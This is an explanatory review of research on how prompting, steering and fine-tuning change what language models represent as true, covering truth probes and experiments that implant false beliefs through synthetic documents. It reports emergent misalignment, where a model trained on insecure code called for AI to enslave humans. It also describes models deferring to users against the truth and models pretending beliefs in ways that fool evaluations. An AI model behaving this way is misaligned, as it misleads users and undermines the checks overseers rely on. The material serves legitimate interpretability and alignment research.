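# How deeply training changes what a language model takes to be true

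## The question and the ways of changing a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one word after another, and there is more than one way to make it assert a falsehood. Asked a plain question about astronomy, such a model will answer that the Earth orbits the Sun, but if told to play Aristotle, it will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with this example. Training a model on false documents can look much the same from outside. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tens of thousands of generated documents about a world in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F, a hundred degrees above the usual temperature. When asked to write a recipe page or the software for a smart oven, the model tended to use the false temperature.

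The model playing Aristotle returns to modern astronomy once the instruction is removed, which looks like a performance. The baking model has no instruction to remove, so its false claim comes from training, but that doesn't show whether the model takes the claim to be true. The training may have changed what the model represents about cakes, or it may have taught the model to keep up a pretence. The difference matters in practice because developers use related methods to make models behave safely, and a change that reaches only a model's answers may not last as long as one that reaches what it reasons from. Internalization is the degree to which an intervention changes what a model represents and reasons from, beyond what it says. It is something to be measured, and the term does not imply inner experience.

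### Weights, activations and training

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through several dozen layers of computation. At every layer, the attention mechanism carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then reworks the list for each token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the words "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next word using only the last layer's list for the last token, so any information that favours "Louisiana" over "banana" has to reach that list.

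The weights are the stored numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how each layer transforms its input. Unlike activations, which differ with every prompt, the weights stay the same until somebody trains or edits the model.

Training comes in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it, and after each prediction the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it to imitate example dialogues, then reward answers that people or other AI models prefer.

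### Ways of making a model assert a claim

Prompting changes only the model's input. To give the model a role, the user or developer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that describes who the character is, when he lived, how he talks and what he could not have known. In-context learning also works through the prompt, but uses examples instead of instructions. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about a historical person's life, written in the first person and without the person's name. The more examples the prompt contained, the more the model answered as that person.

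Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. A common method is to record the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one about truthfulness and one about deception, and subtract one set from the other. Adding the resulting vector at chosen layers pushes the model's output towards one side of the contrast. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's computation to a path across a landscape, where a prompt moves the starting point, steering deflects the path, and fine-tuning reshapes the ground. Removing the prompt or the vector restores the original model, whereas fine-tuning is hard to reverse.

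Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate example responses. Researchers often do it with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix *W* and train a small correction, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. An 8,000-by-8,000 matrix holds 64 million numbers, but two factors of rank 64 hold only about one million. Sturgeon and colleagues trained adapters of that rank on 300 in-character answers for each historical person. Because an adapter can be stored in a separate file, its owner can remove it however much it changed the model. Being able to remove it is therefore a poor guide to how much the model changed while the adapter was in place.

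Character training has more stages. The trainer writes a short constitution describing a character's voice and outlook, has a stronger model answer questions in keeping with it, and trains the target model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. Finally, the trainer fine-tunes the target model on self-descriptions that it writes as the character.

Direct editing changes a model's weights without training it on examples. Methods such as AlphaEdit try to locate the weights that link a subject to a fact and alter them so that the subject leads to a new fact. For example, an edit might change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. These methods are suited to single-sentence facts, so to implant a longer story, Slocum and colleagues had to break it into one-sentence claims and edit in each one.

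Synthetic document fine-tuning, the method behind the baking model, puts the claim into texts like those a model reads in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds, with its background and some of its consequences. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news reports, academic papers and textbooks, generates ideas for documents of each type, and writes and revises them. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the model on the mixture as if it were more pretraining text. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to mention the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions. Unlike role-play fine-tuning, where the assistant itself makes the claims in the training examples, this method requires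 the model to carry the claim over from documents about the world into its own answers. Anthropic also uses the method outside research, training its Claude models on synthetic documents in line with Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should act.

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before the training. Some of these answers called for AI to enslave humans. For the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow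 set of bad examples. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code on purpose, and Betley and colleagues infer that the intent behind the assistant's answers matters as well as their content.

### What belief can mean for a model

Some researchers reject any talk of language models having beliefs, arguing that the models only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many domains. A model might likewise come to track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein consider whether any model does so an empirical question, and accept that the answer may be no.

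The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed settling such questions from behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and assuming it will act accordingly. A system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett applies the strategy to chess computers and, more modestly, to thermostats. He contrasts his position with the idea that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal condition that an examiner could confirm by looking in the head. He also considers belief objective, but holds that only the success of the predictions can establish it.

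Sturgeon and colleagues take a similar approach, though they also examine the model's internal representations. They use "belief" as operational shorthand for a pattern in which the model asserts a claim, reasons from it, holds to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

A model's assertions are not enough to show what it takes to be true, because it may be pretending. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested for the false claim that honey spoils quickly. It used four existing measures, which were multiple-choice questions with the correct answer among the options, multiple-choice questions without it, open questions, and a task of reasoning about which of two versions is true. A model given a system prompt to pretend the claim was true scored 100% on all four, better than a model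 fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about spoiling honey. The post accepts that the measures are sound for models in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to pretend. That is less reassuring for someone developing ways to implant beliefs, because a training method might work by teaching the model to pretend, and the scores would look the same.

Dennett's demand for volume suggests that a wider range of behaviour might tell the two apart. The same author tested a dangerous claim, that bleach is a good sports drink, with questions in which the user plainly meant to drink it. The model instructed to pretend answered in line with the claim only about 20% of the time. But the fine-tuned model did no better, so the result may reflect too hard a test, or weak training, as much as the limits of pretence.

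Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look inside a model because its behaviour is poor evidence of what it believes. An experimenter can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but this doesn't work on a model, which cannot collect winnings. Researchers can, however, inspect and change every number in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag in generating text. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

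Accuracy requires that the representation be correct on subjects where the model should know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. Coherence requires that a statement and its negation get opposite tags, that a paraphrase get the same tag as the original, and that the scheme extend to compound sentences. Uniformity requires that one way of reading the representation work across domains, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use requires that the model draw on the representation when it produces text. An experimenter can test this by pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and checking whether the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

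No condition is enough alone. Many properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences, and a representation of one of those could be accurate and coherent too. Use is the hardest to check, because a model trying to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs. The four conditions apply to a model at a single time, which leaves a gap when comparing a model before and after training. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to say how a model's beliefs should fit together once training has changed its weights.

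Slocum and colleagues offer a standard for that comparison, which they call belief depth. It is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, and they judge it by three properties.

- *Generality* is the use of the claim in tasks that touch it only indirectly. For the cake temperature, they ask about safety rules in a commercial bakery, or for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out.
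- *Robustness* is whether the claim survives scrutiny. They warn the model that its training included something false, have it look for errors in a text that states the claim, let it reason for longer, or set a second model to argue against it over four turns.
- *Internal representation* is the likeness between the activations for the claim and those for true statements, which they assess mainly with truth probes, simple classifiers that separate true from false statements by their activations.

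The tests can give conflicting results, even for the same model. One model was trained on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It then used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

### Style, knowledge and two pictures of depth

An older debate concerned a related question about post-training as a whole. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning, and human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests.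 The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

The hypothesis left "knowledge" and "format" undefined, and critics pointed out that on many tasks performance keeps rising through a great deal of further training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the loose terms with a quantity. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ*, they define

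C(*T*<sub>*δ*</sub> | *θ*) = min { length(*P*) : score of *P* with access to *θ* ≥ *δ* },

the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the score with the model's help. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, but any working program sets an upper limit, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes sufficed for strong performance. Pretraining alone made such performance reachable, though often with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut the length by several orders of magnitude.

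This makes the hypothesis precise but doesn't show how deep a change goes. A false claim about cakes takes up only a few dozen bytes, yet a change that small could still alter what a model represents as true. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) addresses depth more directly by isolating the superficial part of alignment and adding it alone to a base model. That part accounted for much of the gain from alignment, especially in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

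Researchers now have two competing accounts of internalization. One, from Sturgeon and colleagues, is a spectrum, with prompting and role-play fine-tuning at the shallow end and emergent misalignment at the deep end. If depth is a single scale, different tests of it should rank interventions in roughly the same order, and a model that stubbornly defends a claim should also represent it as true.

In the other picture, training can produce several kinds of change, and one can occur without the others. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents from how it uses that representation to produce an answer. Classifiers could tell from the models' activations whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. If training can change how a model uses a representation without changing the representation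 itself, an intervention may rank high on robustness and low on internal representation, and a single figure for its depth would be misleading.

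## How truth is read from a model's activations

Testing whether a model that defends a claim also represents it as true requires a tool that works on its activations alone. The usual tool is a truth probe, which turns the activations for a sentence into a single score that should be higher for true sentences than for false ones. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

### Building a probe

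In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a method that many later studies follow. They start with short, uncontroversial statements labelled true or false, so that a failure is unlikely to occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Each dataset follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets negate the statements with "not" or join two of them with "and" or "or".

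To find out where in the model to look, Marks and Tegmark wrote a prompt that stated that Chicago is in Canada and had the model label the statement true or false. They then replaced the activations, one layer and token at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and recorded which replacements pushed the answer towards "TRUE". Replacements at the city's name and the end of the prompt had this effect, as expected, but so did replacements at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last word is the first token whose activations can reflect the whole statement.

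Most probes therefore read the activation at or near the statement's final token, a vector *x* with several thousand entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a coefficient and adds up the results:

*s*(*x*) = *θ* · *x* + *b*

The coefficients *θ* define a direction in the space of activations, called the truth direction, and the constant *b* sets the zero point. One common way to choose *θ* is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: *θ* = *μ*<sub>true</sub> − *μ*<sub>false</sub>. The other is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and adjusts *θ* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible.

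Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the training statements also vary in how famous the cities are, and fame has its own direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt *θ* away from fame because that separates true from false statements more cleanly, while the difference of means will still follow the average difference between them. In larger models, Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate at classifying statements.

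Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get probabilities that add up to one. A second term in the objective rules out the trivial solution of 0.5 for everything. Features other than truth may also meet these conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is their wording, and then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge, which it may not be.

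Researchers also have to choose which layer to read. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the layer where the distance between the true and false classes is largest relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaked at layer 12 of 32. For the older Llama-2-7B, only statements about Spanish vocabulary produced a clear peak.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and chose layers partly by how well a probe did on a dataset left out of its training. They trained the probes on plain text but applied them to statements in a chat format, so they checked whether the probes still worked in that format. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 70-billion-weight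 Llama 3.3, the AUC was 0.92 at layer 56 but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. They report results at both layer 30 and layer 56, and this check is a reason to trust the layer 30 results less.

The last step is to test the probe on statements unlike those it was trained on. A probe trained only on cities might have learned which place names tend to occur together, which would not help it with arithmetic or vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested them on Spanish translations. Every type of probe was more than 95% accurate in the two larger of the three models they studied. Training on statements together with their opposites helped, probably because a feature that correlates with truth in one set correlates with falsehood in the other.

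Bao and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough classifier would find a "truth direction" in any large set of numbers by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Probes trained on the random model's activations reached AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, against 1.0 for the real model, so the structure comes from pretraining. Levinstein and Herrmann had criticised such probes after finding that those trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". Bao and colleagues saw the same failure on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B the probes worked on all six. They conclude that the failures occur because weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and not because of a flaw in the probes. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 (chance level) as a success, which is a low bar.

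### Probe lift

A raw score means little by itself. Chat formatting alone can raise or lower the scores of all statements together, and a probe fitted on another model has its own scale. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore calibrate each probe against statements whose truth is known. If *m*<sub>F</sub> is the mean score of the false statements and *m*<sub>T</sub> the mean score of the true ones, the calibrated score of a claim *c* is

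*z*(*c*) = (*s*(*c*) − *m*<sub>F</sub>) / (*m*<sub>T</sub> − *m*<sub>F</sub>)

so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Probe lift is the change in this score:

lift(*c*) = *z*<sub>after</sub>(*c*) − *z*<sub>before</sub>(*c*)

In an example with invented numbers, a probe on the original model gives false statements an average score of −4, true statements an average of 6, and the claim that cakes bake at 450°F a score of −3. The claim's calibrated score is (−3 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.10, close to the average falsehood. After training, a new probe gives averages of −2 and 6 and scores the claim at 2. The calibrated score is now (2 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.50, halfway between the average falsehood and the average truth. The lift is the difference between the two calibrated scores, 0.40.

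The scale measures distance between two averages, so a claim's being halfway along it does not mean that the model gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. Studies tend to report the mean lift over many claims. A mean lift of 0.3 could come from every claim moving about a third of the way, or from three claims in ten moving the whole way while the rest did not move.

### Frozen and retrained probes

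Fine-tuning changes the weights below the layer that a probe reads, so the same sentence produces different activations afterwards. The direction that encodes truth can also rotate, because training rewards only the model's output and the layers above the probe can adapt to a new direction. Researchers measure this rotation by the cosine of the angle between the old and new probe directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Sturgeon and colleagues found hardly any rotation after role-play fine-tuning and a good deal after emergent misalignment. They kept the original probe for prompts and in-context examples, which leave the weights unchanged, although truth directions can flip even during a conversation.

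A frozen probe, fitted on the original model, shows whether a claim has moved along the original truth direction. If the trained model encodes truth partly along some other direction, the frozen probe detects only part of the change. A retrained probe finds whatever direction now separates true statements from false ones. But because the probe has changed along with the model, it may also respond to something that training has tied to truth, such as a topic.

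In the invented example, suppose the trained model's truth direction has rotated. The frozen probe then gives the baking claim a raw score of −1. Its average scores for true and false statements are also closer together than before, at 1 and −3.

| Reading (all numbers invented) | False mean | True mean | Claim's raw score | Calibrated score | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −4 | 6 | −3 | 0.10 | – |
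| Trained model, retrained probe | −2 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Trained model, frozen probe, original means | −4 | 6 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Trained model, frozen probe, new means | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With its original means, the frozen probe measures only half the lift. Recalculating the means on the trained model recovers the rest, so the shortfall in this case came from the scale set by the original means.

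The choice of probe also matters in real data. In Llama models that had been through character training, Sturgeon and colleagues compared false claims that the character would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The believed claims rose more, by 0.04 on the frozen probe, 0.20 on a retrained one, and 0.39 on the frozen direction with new means. To check that the probes were not responding to the character's period and subject, they removed the direction that separates the two kinds of claim from the activations, and 61% of the gap remained. All of these differences are positive, so the sign of the effect looks secure, but its size is much less certain. A lift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which probe produced it.

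### One truth direction or many

Any lift figure rests on the assumption that one direction works for all the statements in question. Some studies have found probes that transfer widely, while others have found nearly unrelated directions for different tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both findings are right, because a model can contain both general and specialised truth directions.

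One study used datasets for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but it failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55 on each. In the first, the model had dropped its original answer to a science question in favour of one suggested by a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on a single type had not found.

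To show that specialised directions also exist, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from the activations, and repeated this until they had removed several general directions. Probes they then trained on a single type of truth were still accurate on that type but close to chance on the others.

The angle between two probes largely predicts whether one will work on the other's data, provided the angle is measured in the right way. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all of their variation fell within fewer than 100, so most of the dimensions added only noise to the comparison. Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

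cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*a*, *b*) = *a*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*b* / (√(*a*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*a*) · √(*b*<sup>⊤</sup>Σ*b*))

This accounted for 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Both probes in each pair came from the same model, so the result does not directly apply to the angle between a probe fitted before fine-tuning and one fitted after. Still, rotations reported as ordinary cosines may be misleading, since two probes can differ widely in dimensions that hardly affect their scores.

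Probes transferred well among the five types of truth, which is encouraging for measuring implanted beliefs, because a probe trained on cities and vocabulary may also give sensible readings for moral claims. The failures on lying arose where a user or an instruction gave the model a reason to say something other than its plain answer. A persona prompt does much the same, so probe readings taken under one may also be unreliable. Post-training also changes how a model represents truth. Probes trained on the non-ethical types of truth detected the model's deference to users with an AUC of 0.74 in the pretrained Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in its chat version. Two versions of a model can therefore give different probe readings even when no particular belief has changed, because training has reorganised how they represent truth in general.

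### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with one direction places every statement on a scale from true to false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested common probes on statements about which a model can have no information. These statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The tests covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, and an added statistical procedure let each probe abstain from choosing between true and false. The probes still often labelled these statements true or false with confidence.

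Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace the problem to three assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. When they fitted separate directions for "true" and "false", the two were far from exact opposites, and a probe with a third category for "neither" classified statements much better. The second is that the experimenter's labels match the model's information. The statement that Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for calling it false. For the same reason, a middling score may mean that the model is uncertain or only that the probe is weak. The third assumption is that the final token contains the whole signal. Probes trained on the last token did much worse when tested on every token of a sentence, often classifying words such as "the city of" as true or false before the sentence had asserted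 anything.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) changed how they labelled statements that are neither true nor false when training a probe, then measured how far the probe's boundary moved. Relabelling statements about unfamiliar, invented entities moved it most, while relabelling statements from well-known fiction moved it less. Familiarity therefore seems to have its own effect on where the probe places a statement.

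This makes lift harder to interpret for some implanted claims. The original model already has information about how hot an oven should be, so a rise in the score of a false baking claim can plausibly reflect a revision of that information. It has no information about an invented event, but a two-ended probe may still place a claim about the event near the false end. Some of the lift after training could then come from the event having become familiar.

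### Traces of the training itself

Training can also change a model's activations in ways unrelated to what the model represents as true. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible but wrong ones, then used probes to distinguish the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones. Before fine-tuning, the same procedure reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84. Afterwards, the AUC reached 1.0 within the first three layers in four models, and was 0.9997 in the fifth.

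A control experiment weakens this evidence that training on falsehoods reshapes a model's representation of truth. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random subsets of data, chosen without regard to whether the answers were correct. Probes could also tell these two versions apart almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Any two rounds of fine-tuning apparently leave different signatures, and a probe can succeed by recognising which adapter produced an activation. The direction that separated the two random versions had little in common with the honesty direction, which suggests that the honesty direction was not purely a signature of this kind. But when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the honesty direction's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance.

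Probe lift avoids part of this problem. It compares true and false statements within the same model, so a signature that shifts every activation equally also shifts both reference means and cancels out of the calibrated score. A signature specific to the trained topic would still affect the score. The best protection against that is a set of false claims on the same topic that the training did not endorse, like those Sturgeon and colleagues used. Slocum and colleagues go further by training adversarial probes to pick out implanted claims.

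### Truth, likelihood and coherence

True sentences are often also probable. After "The city of Paris is in", the word "France" is both likely and correct, so a probe could score well by detecting only likelihood. Marks and Tegmark tested for this with negated statements, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. On datasets where true statements tended to be less probable, these probes did worse than chance, while the truth probes were much more accurate. Likelihood alone therefore cannot explain how truth probes work in an ordinary model.

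Fine-tuning on false documents makes the false claim more probable as text, whatever else it does, so a probe even slightly sensitive to likelihood will score the claim somewhat higher. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", and tens of thousands of documents that all assert a claim will make it look commonly believed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. They ruled out the narrower possibility that the probe reads what a character would endorse. A separate classifier distinguished believed from rejected falsehoods with 95% accuracy, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction.

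The main reply to these worries is a causal test. If the model uses the direction to judge statements, shifting the activations along it should change those judgements. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish translations. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements about cities, both plain and negated, scored 0.85. Subtracting it to make true statements look false scored 0.97. The direction from logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the translations about as well.

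This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. A direction computed from the difference in mean activations between likely and unlikely text, which has no factual content, still scored 0.70 in the false-to-true test. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so the test could hardly separate them. A cleaner test would use statements where truth and probability conflict.

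Later experiments further weakened the link between how well a direction detects truth and how well it steers a model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) constructed a continuous range of directions between the difference of means and a version corrected for the spread within each class. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models, adjusting the strength of each steering push so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for detection. A good detector has to give less weight to dimensions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, but that correction does not help steering, so a probe that steers badly may still detect truth correctly.

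The general truth direction did poorly in a causal test by Ying and colleagues. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-8B along specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a composite that a probe can read but the model does not use. If so, it would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and uniformity conditions for a belief-like representation but fail their use condition.

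All of these causal tests used models not trained to assert falsehoods, so they do not show what effect a retrained probe's direction has after such training. Zolfaghari came closer by using the direction that separates the "dishonest" versions of each model from the "honest" ones, but steered only the honest versions, which had been fine-tuned on correct answers. The effects were small and did not grow steadily with steering strength, and many of the steered outputs Zolfaghari inspected had broken down into repeated fragments, so the results are inconclusive.

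## Implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained models on falsehoods, then tested whether the models believed them, using both truth probes and behavioural tests. They compared three ways of implanting a claim: a system prompt, direct editing of the weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning. Document fine-tuning gave the deepest beliefs overall, but the depth varied a good deal with how plausible the claim was to the model beforehand.

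### The claims and the methods

The researchers wrote 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility. Two of the levels depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

| Grade | Number | Example | What the original model had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge that contradicts the claim |
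| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Some reports of the true outcome |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days | No reports of the event |

The full cake claim is stranger than the temperature alone, because it also involves frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

The researchers ran most of the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, implanting one claim at a time. For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts per claim, each meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the prompt that did best on a test called context comparison, in which the model reads full accounts of the true and the false world and says which is more likely. They used AlphaEdit for the editing method and the usual mixture of synthetic documents and web pages for fine-tuning.

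Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. Ambiguous answers did not count, so a score is the share of the remaining answers that fitted the false version. This makes the scores for events after the cutoff harder to interpret, because on direct questions about them the original model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time. The original model also often gave answers that fitted the false version. The researchers had picked surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was that nothing so surprising had happened.

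### Using the claim

The first group of tests checks whether a model applies a claim that the question never mentions. Prompted models and document-trained models both passed. On practical tasks such as writing software, both used the false claim at a high rate, except when the claim was egregious. They also used it when asked about its consequences and when making rough numerical estimates. For instance, the model trained on the cake documents assumed that ovens run at 450°F when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. A model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

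AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, partly because stories do not split well into single sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough for the method but doesn't identify the amendment. A sentence with enough context to identify it gives the method a muddled representation to edit. Adding many rewordings of each sentence did not help.

Slocum and colleagues published sample answers for another claim, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices in Fibonacci ratios. They asked each model to estimate the yearly tuition income of certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance. The document-trained model cited the invented research as a cause of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the invented effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the edited model, which did not mention it. These answers illustrate how a model can repeat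 a claim without using it much in its reasoning, though one answer from each model can't show that the claim caused the difference in estimates.

### Challenging the claim

A prompted model may use a false claim only because it is following the prompt. The second group of tests therefore checks whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. Prompting and document training gave different results on these tests.

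When the models were warned about false training and told to answer from common sense and first principles, the score of the prompted models dropped substantially, but the score of the document-trained models barely fell. When asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model abandoned the false story, gave the amendment's real name and answered that it had been defeated. The document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

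The researchers asked document-trained models to find the errors in an answer supposedly written by a different model. The models usually missed the implanted falsehood, except when it was egregious, in which case the critique substantially lowered their belief in it. Neither prompting nor document training scored high on context comparison for egregious claims. So claims like the one about cakes can influence how a model does a task, but the model may believe them much less when it has to examine them.

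The clearest case is the gravity claim, which the trained model used in physics problems but rejected in a critique. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter, while under the implanted law it falls to an eighth. Training had evidently changed which law the model used for an ordinary problem without erasing the correct one.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this kind of dependence on context, along with possible role-play, as a continuing problem for implanted beliefs. It argues that whether a model holds a belief across contexts probably depends more on the belief's content than on how the model acquired it. If so, checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other, and each belief needs its own tests.

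In debates with Claude Sonnet 4, document-trained models mostly held their position and often argued back with details from their training documents, while prompted models often conceded. But the published Kansas debate suggests that the opposition was not always strong. The opponent mainly objected that such a narrow result should not have had such immediate legal effects, and the document-trained model replied by citing high turnout in rural counties.

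Evidence reduced belief in the implanted claims more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when the researchers simulated a web search that returned a full account of the truth. However, a search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as easily in the other direction. The drop is therefore better evidence of how readily these models accept authoritative text in their context than of how shallow the implanted beliefs are.

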